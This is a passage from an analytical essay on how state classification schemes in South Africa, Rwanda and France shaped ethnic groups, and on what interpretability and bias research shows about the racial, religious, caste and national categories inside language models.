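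Brubaker's example is Kosovo in the late 1990s. The small Kosovo Liberation Army attacked Serbian police to provoke reprisals, which fell mostly on civilians. Solidarity then rose sharply among both Albanians and Serbs, so in Brubaker's view it was more a result of the violence than its cause. In the Romanian city of Cluj, by contrast, politicians fought bitterly over the categories "Romanian" and "Hungarian" throughout the 1990s. Everyone knew these categories, but Brubaker found generally low solidarity within them.

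### The argument that classifying creates groups

These accounts support an argument with five premises:

1. An institution sorts people into categories by a rule.
2. It gives people in different categories different rights, duties or opportunities.
3. People learn their category and take it into account when they choose a school, a spouse, a home or a political party.
4. People in the same category therefore come to share experiences and interests that they would not otherwise have shared, and some of them organise on that basis.
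5. The next count finds a more distinct group than the last one, and officials take this as proof that the category was right.

The classification therefore helped, to some degree, to create the group it describes. The group may have existed beforehand in a looser form, and it does not follow that officials can create a people from nothing. In Cluj, a known and politically charged category still produced little solidarity. The sorting rule may also copy a division that people were already making, in which case the list contributed less to forming the group. South Africa and Rwanda are the usual test cases.

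### South Africa's population register

Before the Population Registration Act of 1950, a South African could be "coloured" (roughly, of mixed descent) under one law and "native" under another. The Act assigned each person a single race for all purposes. Under apartheid, the system of segregation that the National Party introduced after 1948, this classification determined where people could live, whom they could marry and which schools they could attend.

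The act defined a white person as someone who looked white or was generally accepted as white, unless they were generally accepted as coloured. A native was a member of "any aboriginal race or tribe of Africa", in fact or by general acceptance. "Coloured" was the residual category, for anyone who was neither. In Ásta's terms, the act turned a status conferred by neighbours into one conferred by the state.

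The historian Deborah Posel shows in *What's in a name* that the act's designers knew they were not classifying people by biology. The Minister of the Interior called the test of race "the judgement of society". The first classifiers were the census-takers of 1951, many of them poorly educated supporters of the governing party. They and later officials used whatever signs they trusted. According to one report from Johannesburg, playing soccer or having a low bed marked a person as native, while playing rugby or having a high bed marked a person as coloured. One official claimed he could recognise a coloured person by the way he spat.

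By May 1956 officials had dealt with 18,469 cases in which somebody objected to the race a person claimed. Bowker and Star report that about 100,000 people applied for reclassification over the years and that few succeeded. Posel, however, stresses that the great majority of South Africans never contested their classification. Both can be true, because most disputes arose among the roughly one million coloured people. The changes made in 1968 show what the applicants wanted ("Bantu" was by then the official word for black Africans):

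| Change of race in 1968 | Total | At the person's own request |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured to White | 91 | 91 |
| Bantu to Coloured | 136 | 136 |
| White to Coloured | 9 | 1 |
| Coloured to Bantu | 29 | 3 |

All 227 people who moved to a category with more rights had asked to move, compared with 4 of the 38 who moved to one with fewer rights. People responded to the consequences of a category, but these figures do not show that they came to identify with it.

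The words of the appeals come closer to showing this. People who wanted to be coloured rather than native told the boards that their hair was better, that they had a higher standard of living, or that at midday they ate meat, rice and vegetables, "unlike natives". Posel takes this as a sign that official ways of thinking about race had spread widely, and cites Hacking's looping effect. But appellants had reason to use arguments the boards would accept, so some may have repeated the official view without sharing it.

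Bowker and Star also cite survey research from 1975 in which most coloured respondents disapproved of "passing" as white, mainly out of loyalty to the coloured group. In studies from twenty years earlier, the main objection had been that passing split families. If the samples are comparable, people in a category that the law defined only by exclusion had developed some of the solidarity that Brubaker considers necessary for a group. In the same decade, the Black Consciousness movement urged Africans, Indians and coloured people to unite as "black". It rejected the state's boundaries, but the group it appealed to was everyone the state had classed as not white.

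Parliament repealed the act in 1991, but the categories remain in use. Employment equity law uses them to direct opportunities to people whom apartheid held back, because apartheid used the same categories to discriminate. Posel considers this justified but worries that it preserves apartheid's racial classifications.

### Identity papers in Rwanda

Belgium took over Rwanda from Germany during the First World War and ruled it, largely through Tutsi chiefs, until 1962. Most Rwandans were Hutu, a minority were Tutsi, and very few were Twa. According to the usual account, which appears on the genocide-commemoration site Kwibuka, Belgium introduced ethnic identity cards in 1932, and killers used such cards in 1994 to pick out Tutsi.

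The historian Léon Saur corrects the first half of this account in *Rwanda*, his summary of research on colonial identity papers. He writes that from the second half of 1930 the Belgians issued booklets of 16 to 24 pages, never cards, mainly to identify men and check that they had paid tax. The entry for Hutu, Tutsi or Twa was on the fourth page among much other information, and Rwandans found ways to change it. In a chapter also called *Rwanda*, Saur and Edwards add that demographers still thought the census unreliable in the early 1950s.

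Piton (2019) finds in *Le papier conjure-t-il la menace* that the 1930 booklet called this entry "tribe" and the 1944 model called it "race". Piton warns against reading much into the change, since the first booklets were probably just copies of those used in the Belgian Congo. The 1944 model also had a line for the holder's clan, which still mattered in local politics.

Other Belgian policies probably did more than the booklets to separate Hutu from Tutsi. *The Relative Importance of Ethnicity, Class and Race in Colonial Rwanda* (Vervust, 2012) describes how the administration dismissed Hutu chiefs and favoured Tutsi in schools and courts. It also imposed taxes and forced labour on individual men, whereas earlier rulers had made demands on whole lineages. Yet most Tutsi were not rich. Research from the mid-1950s found no significant difference in income between rural Hutu and rural Tutsi,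 although their positions under the chiefs differed.

A Hutu-led government introduced ethnic identity cards after independence, in the 1960s, and used them to enforce quotas on Tutsi. Officials constantly suspected Tutsi of obtaining false papers, and some Tutsi did have papers with the wrong entry. At a trial in Paris in 2018, the survivor Jovithe Ryaka said that a friend who was a clerk had written "Hutu" on Ryaka's new card as a favour. The mayor fined the clerk 500 francs and issued another card that read "Tutsi".

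During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, killers murdered between 800,000 and a million people in about three months. The radio told listeners to check identity papers but warned that papers could be false, and killers then relied on appearance and on what neighbours knew. Piton retells the story of Claudette, a young woman whose Hutu card had let her go to secondary school. When rumours spread about her family, a delegation travelled to her father's home region and learned that her grandfather had once been known as a Tutsi. Neighbours killed her father and grandfather. The cards made it quicker to find victims, but in this family's case the killers did not believe the card. Ramapo College similarly concludes that identity cards do not automatically lead to genocide but make it easier.

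### Groups that are older than the list

Several historians object that the division between Hutu and Tutsi predates Belgian rule. Jan Vansina dates a sharp split to the second half of the nineteenth century. Under King Rwabugiri, who ruled from about 1860 to 1895, people who had lost land to the king had to work for the chiefs to regain access to it, and only Hutu owed this work. In Vansina's account, the split replaced an older and finer scale of wealth and occupation. Catharine Newbury argues that colonial rule made the chiefs more oppressive and defined the people they oppressed in ethnic terms. Jean-Pierre Chrétien describes Hutu and Tutsi before colonisation as identities that passed from father to child, and says that Europeans recast them in racial terms.

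The objection refutes the claim that Belgium invented Hutu and Tutsi, but not the weaker claim that Belgian rule changed what the words meant, which all three historians accept in some version. Vervust concludes that the question of invention has no yes-or-no answer. Politics has also shaped the dispute. Writers sympathetic to the Tutsi have tended to describe harmony before the Europeans arrived, and writers sympathetic to the Hutu, conquest and servitude.

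The history also fits the five premises better than the objection suggests. Rwabugiri's court had no census, but it sorted people by a rule and attached a burden to one of the categories before the list appeared in 1930. Similarly, apartheid's categories in South Africa drew heavily on those of earlier segregation laws, as *Race as Common Sense* (2014) shows. Historians who want to measure the effect of a list therefore have to separate it from the effects of older practices, and neither country offers a clean comparison for doing so.

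### France's limits on ethnic statistics

If official categories harden divisions, a government might decide not to record them. After the genocide, Rwanda took ethnicity off identity cards and rejected ethnic labels in public life. France has a longer tradition of avoiding such categories. Its constitution guarantees equality before the law "without distinction of origin, race or religion", and a 1978 law generally forbids processing data on race, ethnic origin or religion, with exceptions for purposes such as approved research. In 2007 the Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity may use objective facts such as birthplace but may not be based on ethnic origin or race. The French census records nationality and country of birth, and since 2025 it has included an optional question about where people's parents were born.

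The republican case for this policy starts from the idea that the state should deal with citizens as individuals, who should not have to belong to a community to be heard. Opponents of ethnic statistics, among them the demographer Hervé Le Bras, also use a version of the looping argument. They argue that once the state counts people as Black or Arab, those people will have reason to organise as such, and others will see them that way. The categories would also be hard to choose. A Kabyle family from Algeria, for example, speaks a Berber language and might object to "Arab", and some of its members might object to "Muslim".

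The strongest historical reason for caution about official categories is the German occupation of France. In October 1940 the Paris police registered nearly 150,000 Jews in a card file, which they later used to arrest them.

Supporters of ethnic statistics, such as the demographer Patrick Simon, reply that the policy makes discrimination hard to prove. This matters most for indirect discrimination, where a rule that mentions no group still disadvantages one. Proving it requires comparing outcomes between groups. Parents' birthplace is a partial substitute for ethnic data, but it misses the grandchildren of immigrants. It is also of little use for identifying discrimination against Black citizens from Martinique and Guadeloupe, whose families have been French for generations.

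Experiments can fill some of the gap. In a study published in 2010, Claire Adida, David Laitin and Marie-Anne Valfort sent French employers matching applications from two fictional women of Senegalese background, Marie Diouf and Khadija Diouf. Marie's application signalled that she was Catholic and Khadija's that she was Muslim. Marie received about two and a half times as many positive replies, even though no official had classified either woman. Such experiments can reveal bias in how employers respond to applications, but they can't show whether a company promotes its Muslim staff more slowly.

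The republican argument is stronger against registers than against surveys. An anonymous survey answer doesn't determine anyone's school place or give them a criminal record, so it lacks the consequences that made South African and Rwandan categories so powerful. Published totals can still shape how people see themselves and one another, and politicians can use them, but these effects are weaker and harder to trace.

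Software designers face a similar choice. In *Racial categories in Machine Learning*, Benthall and Haynes (2019) argue that a system that ignores race leaves racial inequality unmeasured, but one that records race reinforces the categories. They suggest having algorithms detect patterns of segregation and use those instead of racial labels. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) doubt that this would help, because people would interpret the new categories as races, as customers of genetic-testing companies already do with their ancestry results. People may interpret answers to the French question about parents' birthplace in the same way.

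### When a category changes the people it describes

A category can harm people who don't know about it, but it can change their behaviour and self-understanding only if they know about it, at least roughly. Sandra Laing, the dark-skinned daughter of white South African parents, was ten when her school expelled her in 1966 and officials reclassified her as coloured. Her parents would not explain what was happening, and for a long time she put on her uniform every morning and waited at home. Officials reclassified her as white after two years, but white parents still did not want her in their children's schools. As an adult she knew what the categories meant, and she applied to be reclassified again so that she could legally live with her partner, a black man.

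A job applicant whom a language model marks as "Indian" because of a line about Tamil is in the same position as the child, and may lose an interview without ever learning why. If Tamil speakers suspected that hiring software reacted to the line, some would delete it, which would start a loop.

The category also has to have consequences. In the 2001 census, about 390,000 people in England and Wales gave their religion as Jedi, after the knights in *Star Wars*. Statisticians counted them under "no religion", and no school place or tax depended on the answer. By 2021 the number had fallen below 2,000. People may have tired of the joke, but they also had no practical reason to keep it up. In South Africa, by contrast, a family with a great deal to lose from its classification might switch from Afrikaans to English and stop greeting its darker relatives in the street.

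Finally, institutions have to apply the category consistently, though not necessarily accurately. Apartheid's classifiers disagreed about hair, earlobes and beds, but once one of them had decided, the person's school, workplace and registry office all applied the decision. While different laws could still give the same person different races, people could slip between categories more easily, and some 50,000 disappeared from the coloured population rolls between 1911 and 1921. After 1950 a change of race usually required an official decision. The Cape Town jazz musician Vic Wilkinson went through five classifications as he married women of different races and moved between neighbourhoods. He received the last at fifty, when officials reclassified both him and his Asian wife as coloured so that they could live together with their children.

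## Which group categories have been found inside models

South African officials left statutes, registers and appeal files, so historians can trace how "coloured" became a category. A language model has no such archive. Researchers have to work out where its categories come from by examining its activations or its answers. There are three main hypotheses:

- The official-scheme hypothesis is that features follow the lists that states drew up. Until 2024, American standards counted Lebanese and Iranian people as White, so a model trained mostly on older text should have a "White" feature that covers them too.
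- The majority-usage hypothesis is that features follow the way most English-language text uses the names of groups. A "White" feature should then suggest Europe, and any group's feature should also respond to whatever writers often mention along with that group.
- The own-usage hypothesis is that features follow the names and boundaries people use for themselves. A model should then separate Cherokee from Lakota more readily than it recognises "Native Americans".

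These sources overlap because newspapers repeat census terms and people often describe themselves in official language. Evidence can therefore distinguish between the hypotheses only where their predictions differ. Much of the evidence also comes from what models write, which reveals their features less directly than their activations do.

### Race in Llama, Mistral and Qwen

Besides their work on hospital notes, Hu and colleagues trained probes on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written toxic statements about minorities. They merged its labels into four groups: Asian, Black, Latino and Native American, with "Chinese" counted as Asian and "Mexican" as Latino. Probes on Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and a model from the French company Mistral chose the right group for 75 to 78 percent of statements. These scores show that the information is present in the models, but not that the models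 use it. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) gives the same caution about probes in general.

To see what the probes had picked up, Hu and colleagues calculated which words each direction makes more likely. They then looked for neurons, single units in a layer that each add one fixed direction v to the activation. They ranked the neurons in the last four layers by how closely v lined up with the probe's direction w:

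similarity = (w · v) / (length of w × length of v)

They took the 20 best matches and kept the neurons that promoted words clearly fitting the group. Some of these neurons promoted the group's name, while others promoted places, languages or history. One Llama neuron for "Asian" promoted the surnames Li, Huang and Wang, and one for "Black" promoted Jamaica, Trinidad and Jazz. In all three models, a neuron for "Native American" promoted words such as "colonial" and "colony". A Qwen neuron for "Latino" promoted Spanish, Chile and Mexican, but also the names of two Chinese provinces, Guizhou and Hunan.

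Neurons matched some groups better than others. In Llama and Qwen, neurons for "Latino" were clearly active on statements about Latinos, but several sets of neurons for "Asian" and "Native American" were barely active or had negative activations on statements about their own group. The 20 words closest to Qwen's "Black" direction are code fragments and words unrelated to Black people, although Qwen's probe was about as accurate overall as the others.

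The results for "White" differed from those for the other labels. On hospital sentences that stated a patient's race, the probes were right 90 to 94 percent of the time. But Hu and colleagues list only one readable word for the "White" direction in Qwen, the Chinese character for white, and none in Mistral or Llama. On sentences that only hinted at race, the words for this label included Ukrainian and Polish as well as Russian, the most frequent language among the white patients. The word "white" may be nearly absent because English-language writers often mention race only when someone is not white. It is also the name of a colour, so it appears in many unrelated contexts.

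Neurons for "White" in Qwen and Mistral mostly promoted words for England, France, Germany, Europe and the EU. None of the leading words that Hu and colleagues report for "White" refers to the Middle East, although the official American category included Middle Eastern people until 2024. This counts against the hypothesis that the models' categories follow the official scheme, though the notes may include few Middle Eastern patients.

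Hu and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect what a model answers. They showed each model sentences that hinted at a patient's background and asked it to label the patient as White, Black or African American, or Asian. Llama labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Qwen made 36 errors, mostly of the same kind, and Mistral made 21, mostly labelling White patients as Black.

The researchers took the cases each model had got wrong and reversed the neurons linked to the wrong label, multiplying positive activations by −5 and negative ones by 5 so that each neuron always pushed against that label. Reversing the neurons for explicit race words eliminated the original wrong label and raised correct answers to 100 percent of these cases in Qwen, about 80 percent in Llama and 75 percent in Mistral. Reversing the neurons for countries and languages instead left part of the original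 bias in every model.

Stronger reversals made the results worse. Mistral's answers moved towards Asian instead of White, and Qwen gave an invalid answer 63 percent of the time at a factor of 20. One invalid answer that Hu and colleagues print is "Russian", which was not an option but describes many of these patients better than "White" does. The test covered only guesses about race, so it is unknown whether the same neurons influence diagnosis or treatment.

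Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used SAE features instead of neurons. They took hospital discharge summaries of patients who had reported their race as white or Black, and searched two of Google's Gemma 2 models for the features that best predicted the patient's race. Only 4.3 percent of the summaries mentioned race. In the larger model, the best single feature ranked a random Black patient above a random white patient about 72 percent of the time.

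This feature responded to "African American" and to conditions that are more common among Black patients, but similar features in both models also responded to cocaine use and violence. In the smaller model, the feature was active on incarceration, gunshot wounds and altercations with the police. These associations may come from news and crime reports, which often mention Black people and arrests together, since the patients had described themselves only by ticking a race. The selection method may exaggerate the link, because it favours any feature that separates the two sets of notes. If the notes of Black patients mentioned cocaine more often, the method would have favoured a feature that also responds to cocaine.

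### Five religions and an index of violence

Simbeck and Mahran (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs*, studied Christianity, Islam, Judaism, Hinduism and Buddhism, which are all on the textbook list of "world religions". They wrote short sentences such as "This is the Quran" and "This is a church", ran them through Neuronpedia, and recorded the 20 most active features for each. They did the same for words such as "terrorist" and "extremist". Their Violence Association Index compares how many features each religion shares with the violence prompts:

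index = 100 × (features the religion shares with violence) / (average of that number over the five religions)

A score of 100 is each model's average. Islam scored highest in all five models, at 109 to 122, and the other religions scored 90 to 106.

| Model | Features Islam shares with violence | Features each other religion shares | Index for Islam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 45 | 36 to 37 | 117 |
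| Gemma 2 9B | 22 | 17 | 122 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained to follow instructions | 28 | 24 to 27 | 110 |
| GPT-2 Small | 42 | 35 to 38 | 113 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 to 11 | 109 |

In Llama, Islam differs from Christianity, Judaism and Buddhism by a single feature, and different example sentences could remove that gap. The index also does not adjust for the total number of features that each religion's prompts activated, and a religion with more features has more chances to share some.

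The highest score, 122, conflicts with another number in the same paper. Simbeck and Mahran report that the prompts for all five religions together activated 18 distinct features in Gemma 2 9B. If that count is right, Islam alone can't share 22 features with violence.

The consistency across models is more persuasive than the size of any one gap. By chance alone, a given religion would come first in all five of five independent models about once in 3,000 tries. But these five models are not independent, because three are versions of Gemma 2 and all received the same prompts.

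A second measure gave less consistent results. Simbeck and Mahran collected the passages on which each religion's features were most active and counted those containing any of twelve crime words. Islam had the highest share in the three Gemma models, for example 3.46 percent against 2.44 percent for Christianity in the instruction-trained one. Hinduism had the highest share in GPT-2, at 7.13 percent against 6.88 percent for Islam. It also ranked highest in Llama, at 4.44 percent against 3.23 percent for Islam, and Buddhism was slightly above Islam there too. Simbeck and Mahran suggest that these results reflect text about regions where religion is closely linked to political conflict.

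The same passages mentioned Europe and North America more than any other region for all five religions. Most Hindus and Buddhists live in Asia, so population figures cannot explain this, though the regional focus of English-language websites can. However, the passages come from the text collection Neuronpedia uses, so the pattern may reflect that collection more than the model.

Simbeck and Mahran's results fit the majority-usage hypothesis better than the other two, but their design was unlikely to produce evidence for the others. Sentences about well-known scriptures and buildings cannot show whether a model treats Ahmadis as Muslims or has any feature for the Indian tribal religion Sarna.

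### Caste in generated stories

Most of the evidence on caste comes from what models write. For *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), Seth, Choudhary and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. Half of the prompts asked the model to mention the main characters' caste. The researchers looked up each caste name in central and state government lists and sorted the stories into General castes, Other Backward Classes (OBC), Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes. They compared this breakdown with each state's population.

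General castes, which include most of the traditionally dominant groups, were heavily over-represented when the model wrote each story afresh. In Uttar Pradesh, their share of birth stories was 54 percentage points higher than their share of the population, and their share of death stories was 57 points higher. When the researchers showed the model its earlier stories and asked for another or a different one, the balance changed unpredictably. In some cases General castes became under-represented in Rajasthan and Odisha, but they remained over-represented in birth stories from Uttar Pradesh and Tamil Nadu. Hindus were over-represented in all four states, and this hardly changed in three of them.

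Seth and colleagues attribute their population shares to the 2011 census, which is a poor baseline for this purpose because it counted only Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes separately. The division of everyone else into OBC and General must come from another estimate, and the main finding depends on it. A gap of more than 50 points would probably remain with a better estimate, but smaller gaps might not.

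The researchers also assigned the four legal classes when they coded the stories. The model itself wrote caste names, typically Rajput in Rajasthan, Brahmin in Uttar Pradesh, and Chettiar or Vellalar in Tamil Nadu. People use these names for themselves, but they are also the names of prominent groups that appear often in print. The model did worse with less prominent groups. In Odisha, the researchers could not find 18.2 percent of the model's caste names in government lists or on the web. Stories about tribal communities there used the word "Tribal" without naming a tribe.

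Marriages in the stories suggest that the model handled caste mostly as a label. Seth and colleagues counted a couple as mixed if the partners came from different classes among General, OBC and Scheduled Castes. If a writer picked each partner's class at random, the expected share of mixed couples would be

p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + p₃(1 − p₃)

where each p is one class's share of the population. With shares of 30, 50 and 20 percent, for example, 62 percent of couples would be mixed. The model's rates were far above the real ones and roughly in line with this formula. Marriage within the group is a large part of what makes a caste a caste, and this rule was largely missing from the stories. Another possible reason is that love across caste lines makes a better plot, since many of these stories were about families learning to accept a match.

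Seth and colleagues conclude that the model overrepresents majorities relative to their share of its training text. They couldn't measure this because they didn't have that text. They argue instead that Muslims rarely appeared unless the prompt specified them, even though a great deal of digital text by and about Indian Muslims exists.

A model can also react to a group's customs without reacting to its name. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on questions that could not be answered from the text provided. Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer when the text said "Muslim" or used the name Mohammed, but gave a stereotyped answer when it described a person who prays five times a day. In models with public weights, such cues produced over six times as much bias as explicit labels, and caste cues, such as the sacred thread that many Brahmins wear, produced the most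 bias. Vedula and colleagues dropped race from the study because their annotators could not agree on a cue for any race.

### Local groups in Goa

Goa, a small state on India's west coast, was a Portuguese colony until 1961. Many of its social groups are unknown elsewhere in India. They include the Render, who tap palm trees for toddy, the Tarvottis, who are seafarers, and the Chardo, a caste found only in Goa. *AmchiBias* (Barbosa, Padó and Weeber, 2026) contains 313 pairs of sentences about 37 Goan groups, in English and in Konkani, the state's official language. The sentences in a pair differ only in the group they name, for example "Many Chardo own ancestral houses" and "Many Gaudas own ancestral houses". The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence, so 50 means no preference.

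In English, the five models scored between 50.2 and 62.3. The two highest-scoring models, both built for Indian languages, had stronger associations for groups known across India, such as Hindus, Muslims and Kshatriyas, than for local ones. The difference was 16 points in one model and 20 in the other. Barbosa and colleagues conclude that these models had learned pan-Indian stereotypes instead of Goan ones.

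In Konkani, all five models had bias scores between 49.2 and 53.4, which could mean either that they were unbiased or that they could not process the sentences. To find out which, Barbosa and colleagues checked how often each model ranked a meaningful Konkani sentence above a meaningless one. The two general multilingual models did so 43.5 and 52.7 percent of the time, which is about chance, so their low bias scores reflect an inability to process the language. The three Indian-language models reached 80 to 91 percent, so they could process Konkani but apparently lacked the Goan associations. One of them, MuRIL, was trained on only 46 Konkani documents, with fewer than 39,000 words in total.

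These results are difficult to reconcile with the own-usage hypothesis, at least for small groups, because a people with only 46 documents of its own writing can hardly shape a model's categories. Usage also varies within a group. The researchers asked three Goans from different regions and religious backgrounds which stereotypes were current in Goa, and they agreed only moderately. The models are also an older type that fills in missing words, and Barbosa and colleagues measured the probabilities of sentences, not features.

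*IndiCASA* (Santhosh G S, Akshay Govind S and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap at the national level. A statement that places a Dalit family in a luxurious mansion contradicts a common Indian stereotype, while one that places a Brahmin family there confirms it. Standard models for comparing sentences barely separated the two kinds of statement until the researchers trained one on 2,575 examples, and the distinction it then made came from the researchers' own labels.

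### Disputed territories and the language of the question

Regions allow a more direct comparison of usages, because the parties to a territorial dispute often write in different languages. In *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) collected 251 disputed territories from a Wikipedia list and asked models, in each claimant's main language, which country the territory belonged to. GPT-4 named the country in control 76.9 percent of the time when asked in that country's language, and 63.2 percent when asked in a rival claimant's.

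GPT-4 chose Russia when asked about Crimea in Russian, and Ukraine when asked in Ukrainian. For the Golan Heights, which Israel took from Syria, it chose Israel in both Hebrew and Arabic. When told to reason from the population's language and religion, it still chose Israel in Hebrew but switched to Syria in Arabic. The Arabic answer relied on the claim that the population is Muslim, although most Arabs in the Golan are Druze, who follow a separate religion.

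The design uses official categories. Li and colleagues took their list of countries from an international standard and gave each country one majority language and one religion. Russia and Ukraine can therefore be claimants to Crimea, but Crimean Tatars cannot. The study presents the Indian and Pakistani claims to Kashmir in Hindi and Urdu, not Kashmiri.

Newer models also answer differently depending on the language. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, gave GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash twenty statements about the war in Ukraine, some of them about Crimea, in 112 languages. Half supported a Russian position and half a Ukrainian one. The score is the average agreement with the Russian statements minus the average agreement with the Ukrainian ones, on a scale from −100 to 100. The models leaned towards Ukraine in every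 language, most strongly in Ukrainian (−70.5) and much less in Russian (−45.0).

Chupilkin then assigned the scores to countries by their official languages. Countries whose languages produced answers closer to Russia's position tended to have a more favourable public view of Russia (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries) and to give Ukraine less aid relative to the size of their economies (−0.71 across 41 donors). Chupilkin proposes that competing propaganda enters the training text in each language, but did not trace any of it.

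Part of the spread may simply reflect poor comprehension. The weakest lean towards Ukraine, −27.3, was in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic with little written text. A model that understood nothing would agree equally with both sides and score zero, so poor comprehension can look like sympathy for Russia. A check like the one for Konkani would help test this. Poor comprehension is less likely to explain the difference between Russian and Ukrainian, which both have plenty of text.

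The effect also appears outside Europe. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025), Guey, Zhang and colleagues found that every model they tested, including the American ones, leaned more towards China in Mandarin than in English. The developer's location mattered about as much as the language. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) covers several disputes, including the one over the islands that Koreans call Dokdo and Japanese call Takeshima. Questions in Korean had the strongest effect and often produced answers that favoured Korea. A Korean speaker would ordinarily write "Dokdo", the name associated with Korea's claim, so some of the language effect may come from the name.

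In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about 21 disputed inventions in twelve languages. Models had about 80 percent higher odds of naming a claimant when asked in the language associated with that person. They named Alexander Popov as an inventor of radio in 85 percent of answers in Russian and in about half of answers in other languages. But they named Alexander Graham Bell and the Wright brothers in nearly every answer, whatever the language, so the English-language version of history reaches everyone, while other versions mostly reach people who already share them.

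### Official lists, majority usage or the groups' own words

Official classification schemes explain the least about which group categories models contain. Official categories appear throughout these studies, but usually because researchers supplied them as probe labels, legal classes of caste or lists of countries. When a model's words were not restricted to the official scheme, they often departed from it. "White" was associated with Europe, "Black" with prisons and the Caribbean, and caste appeared as the names of prominent groups instead of legal classes.

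Countries are a partial exception. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that switching off the neurons for one country lowered scores most on questions about that country, but also tended to lower them for related cultures. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026), Khanuja, Liu and colleagues also found features that neighbouring countries share. Country names appear constantly in ordinary text, so majority usage would produce the same pattern without any influence from official lists.

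The majority-usage hypothesis fits most of the evidence but needs two changes. It should account for majority usage in the language of the question as well as in English. It should also account for the further training models receive after learning from text, which may explain why Llama declined to answer about a "Muslim" but not about someone who prays five times a day. A model's reaction to a group's name can therefore be a poor guide to what it has learned about the group.

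A group's own usage has some influence when there is a lot of text in its language, as there is for Russians and Koreans. Even then, it is hard to separate from the official position, because that text includes schoolbooks, state media and government websites. Russian-language text about Crimea therefore reflects more than how Russian speakers talk about it, and it is little evidence of how Crimean Tatars do. For groups that appear mostly in other people's writing, the evidence suggests that models don't follow the group's own usage. The 20 words closest to Llama's "Native American" direction include "Indians", "tribes" and "reservation", but no Native nation's name. However, that list leaves out any name that the model splits into several tokens, and it comes from a probe trained on insults.

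A better test would hold the language constant and compare how a model represents English text about Native Americans, Dalits or Tamils when members of those groups wrote it and when outsiders did. If the same features responded in the same way to both, the distinction between majority usage and the groups' own usage would matter less than it now seems to.

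## How researchers' methods shape the categories they find

Before Hu and colleagues trained their probes on ToxiGen, they counted "Chinese" as Asian and "Mexican" as Latino. The probes then recovered "Asian" and "Latino", and a reader might conclude that the models use these two categories. That conclusion depends on four claims, each of which has to follow from the one before it:

1. A probe predicts the label from a model's activations on new text.
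2. The activations contain information about the label.
3. The model has a category that matches the label.
4. The model uses this category to produce its answers.

The step from claim 1 to claim 2 is the safest, but a high probe score means little without a baseline. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a flexible enough probe can recover any property that can be computed from the input. A probe may also pick up something that merely accompanies the label, such as word frequency, which correlates with part of speech (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). The steps to claims 3 and 4 are much weaker.

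### Four groups of names and seven ways to divide them

Suppose that a model holds only three numbers for each name it reads, and that a researcher averages these numbers for Chinese, Malay, Tamil and Punjabi names. In this invented example, the averages are:

| Names | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Malay | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Tamil | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Punjabi | −1 | −1 | 1 |

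These points are the corners of a regular tetrahedron, a pyramid with four identical triangular faces, so every group is equally far from the other three. There are seven ways to divide four groups into two classes. A flat plane, which is all a simple probe can draw, separates the classes in every case:

| One class | The other class | Test for the first class |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil, Punjabi | Chinese, Malay | x < 0 |
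| Malay, Punjabi | Chinese, Tamil | y < 0 |
| Malay, Tamil | Chinese, Punjabi | z < 0 |
| Chinese | the rest | x + y + z > 0 |
| Malay | the rest | x − y − z > 0 |
| Tamil | the rest | y − x − z > 0 |
| Punjabi | the rest | z − x − y > 0 |

The first division separates Singapore's "Indian" category from the other two groups. The third groups Chinese names with Punjabi ones, which a census is unlikely to do. A probe trained on either division would succeed, so its success cannot show which of the seven divisions the model has as a category, if any.

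The result does not depend on these particular numbers. A probe in three dimensions has three weights and a constant, which makes four unknowns. If the researcher wants a score of +1 for the groups in one class and −1 for the groups in the other, the four averages give four equations:

w · x_i + b = y_i

Here x_i is the average for group i, and y_i is that group's target score. The equations have a solution for every choice of targets as long as the four averages are in general position, meaning they do not all lie in one plane.

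Testing the probe on new names does not solve the problem. If names from the same group have similar activations, a new Punjabi name will land near the Punjabi average and therefore on the correct side of all seven planes.

There are 2^(n−1) − 1 ways to divide n groups into two classes. For China's 56 nationalities, that is about 36 quadrillion. GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 dimensions, enough to separate the averages of up to 769 groups in every one of these ways if the averages are in general position. The tetrahedron is also a realistic shape, since *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes earlier work in which a concept with several possible values typically formed a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or their equivalent in higher dimensions).

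The distances between groups provide information that the probe's success does not. If the Tamil and Punjabi averages were close together, the gap between that pair and the other two groups would be wider than the gap between pairs in either of the other two-and-two splits. A researcher could report these gaps, or group the averages by distance without using labels. This would show which names the model represents similarly, though not why. Tamil and Punjabi names might be close because writers mention both in connection with India, or because many documents copy the census heading.

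### What control tasks and causal tests add

In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed a check called a control task. The researcher gives each word a random label, the same wherever the word appears, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe that does well on random labels must be memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used a variant with shuffled labels when testing whether a count is odd or even. Control probes scored between 0.498 and 0.502, where guessing gives 0.5, and the real probes scored at least 0.9997.

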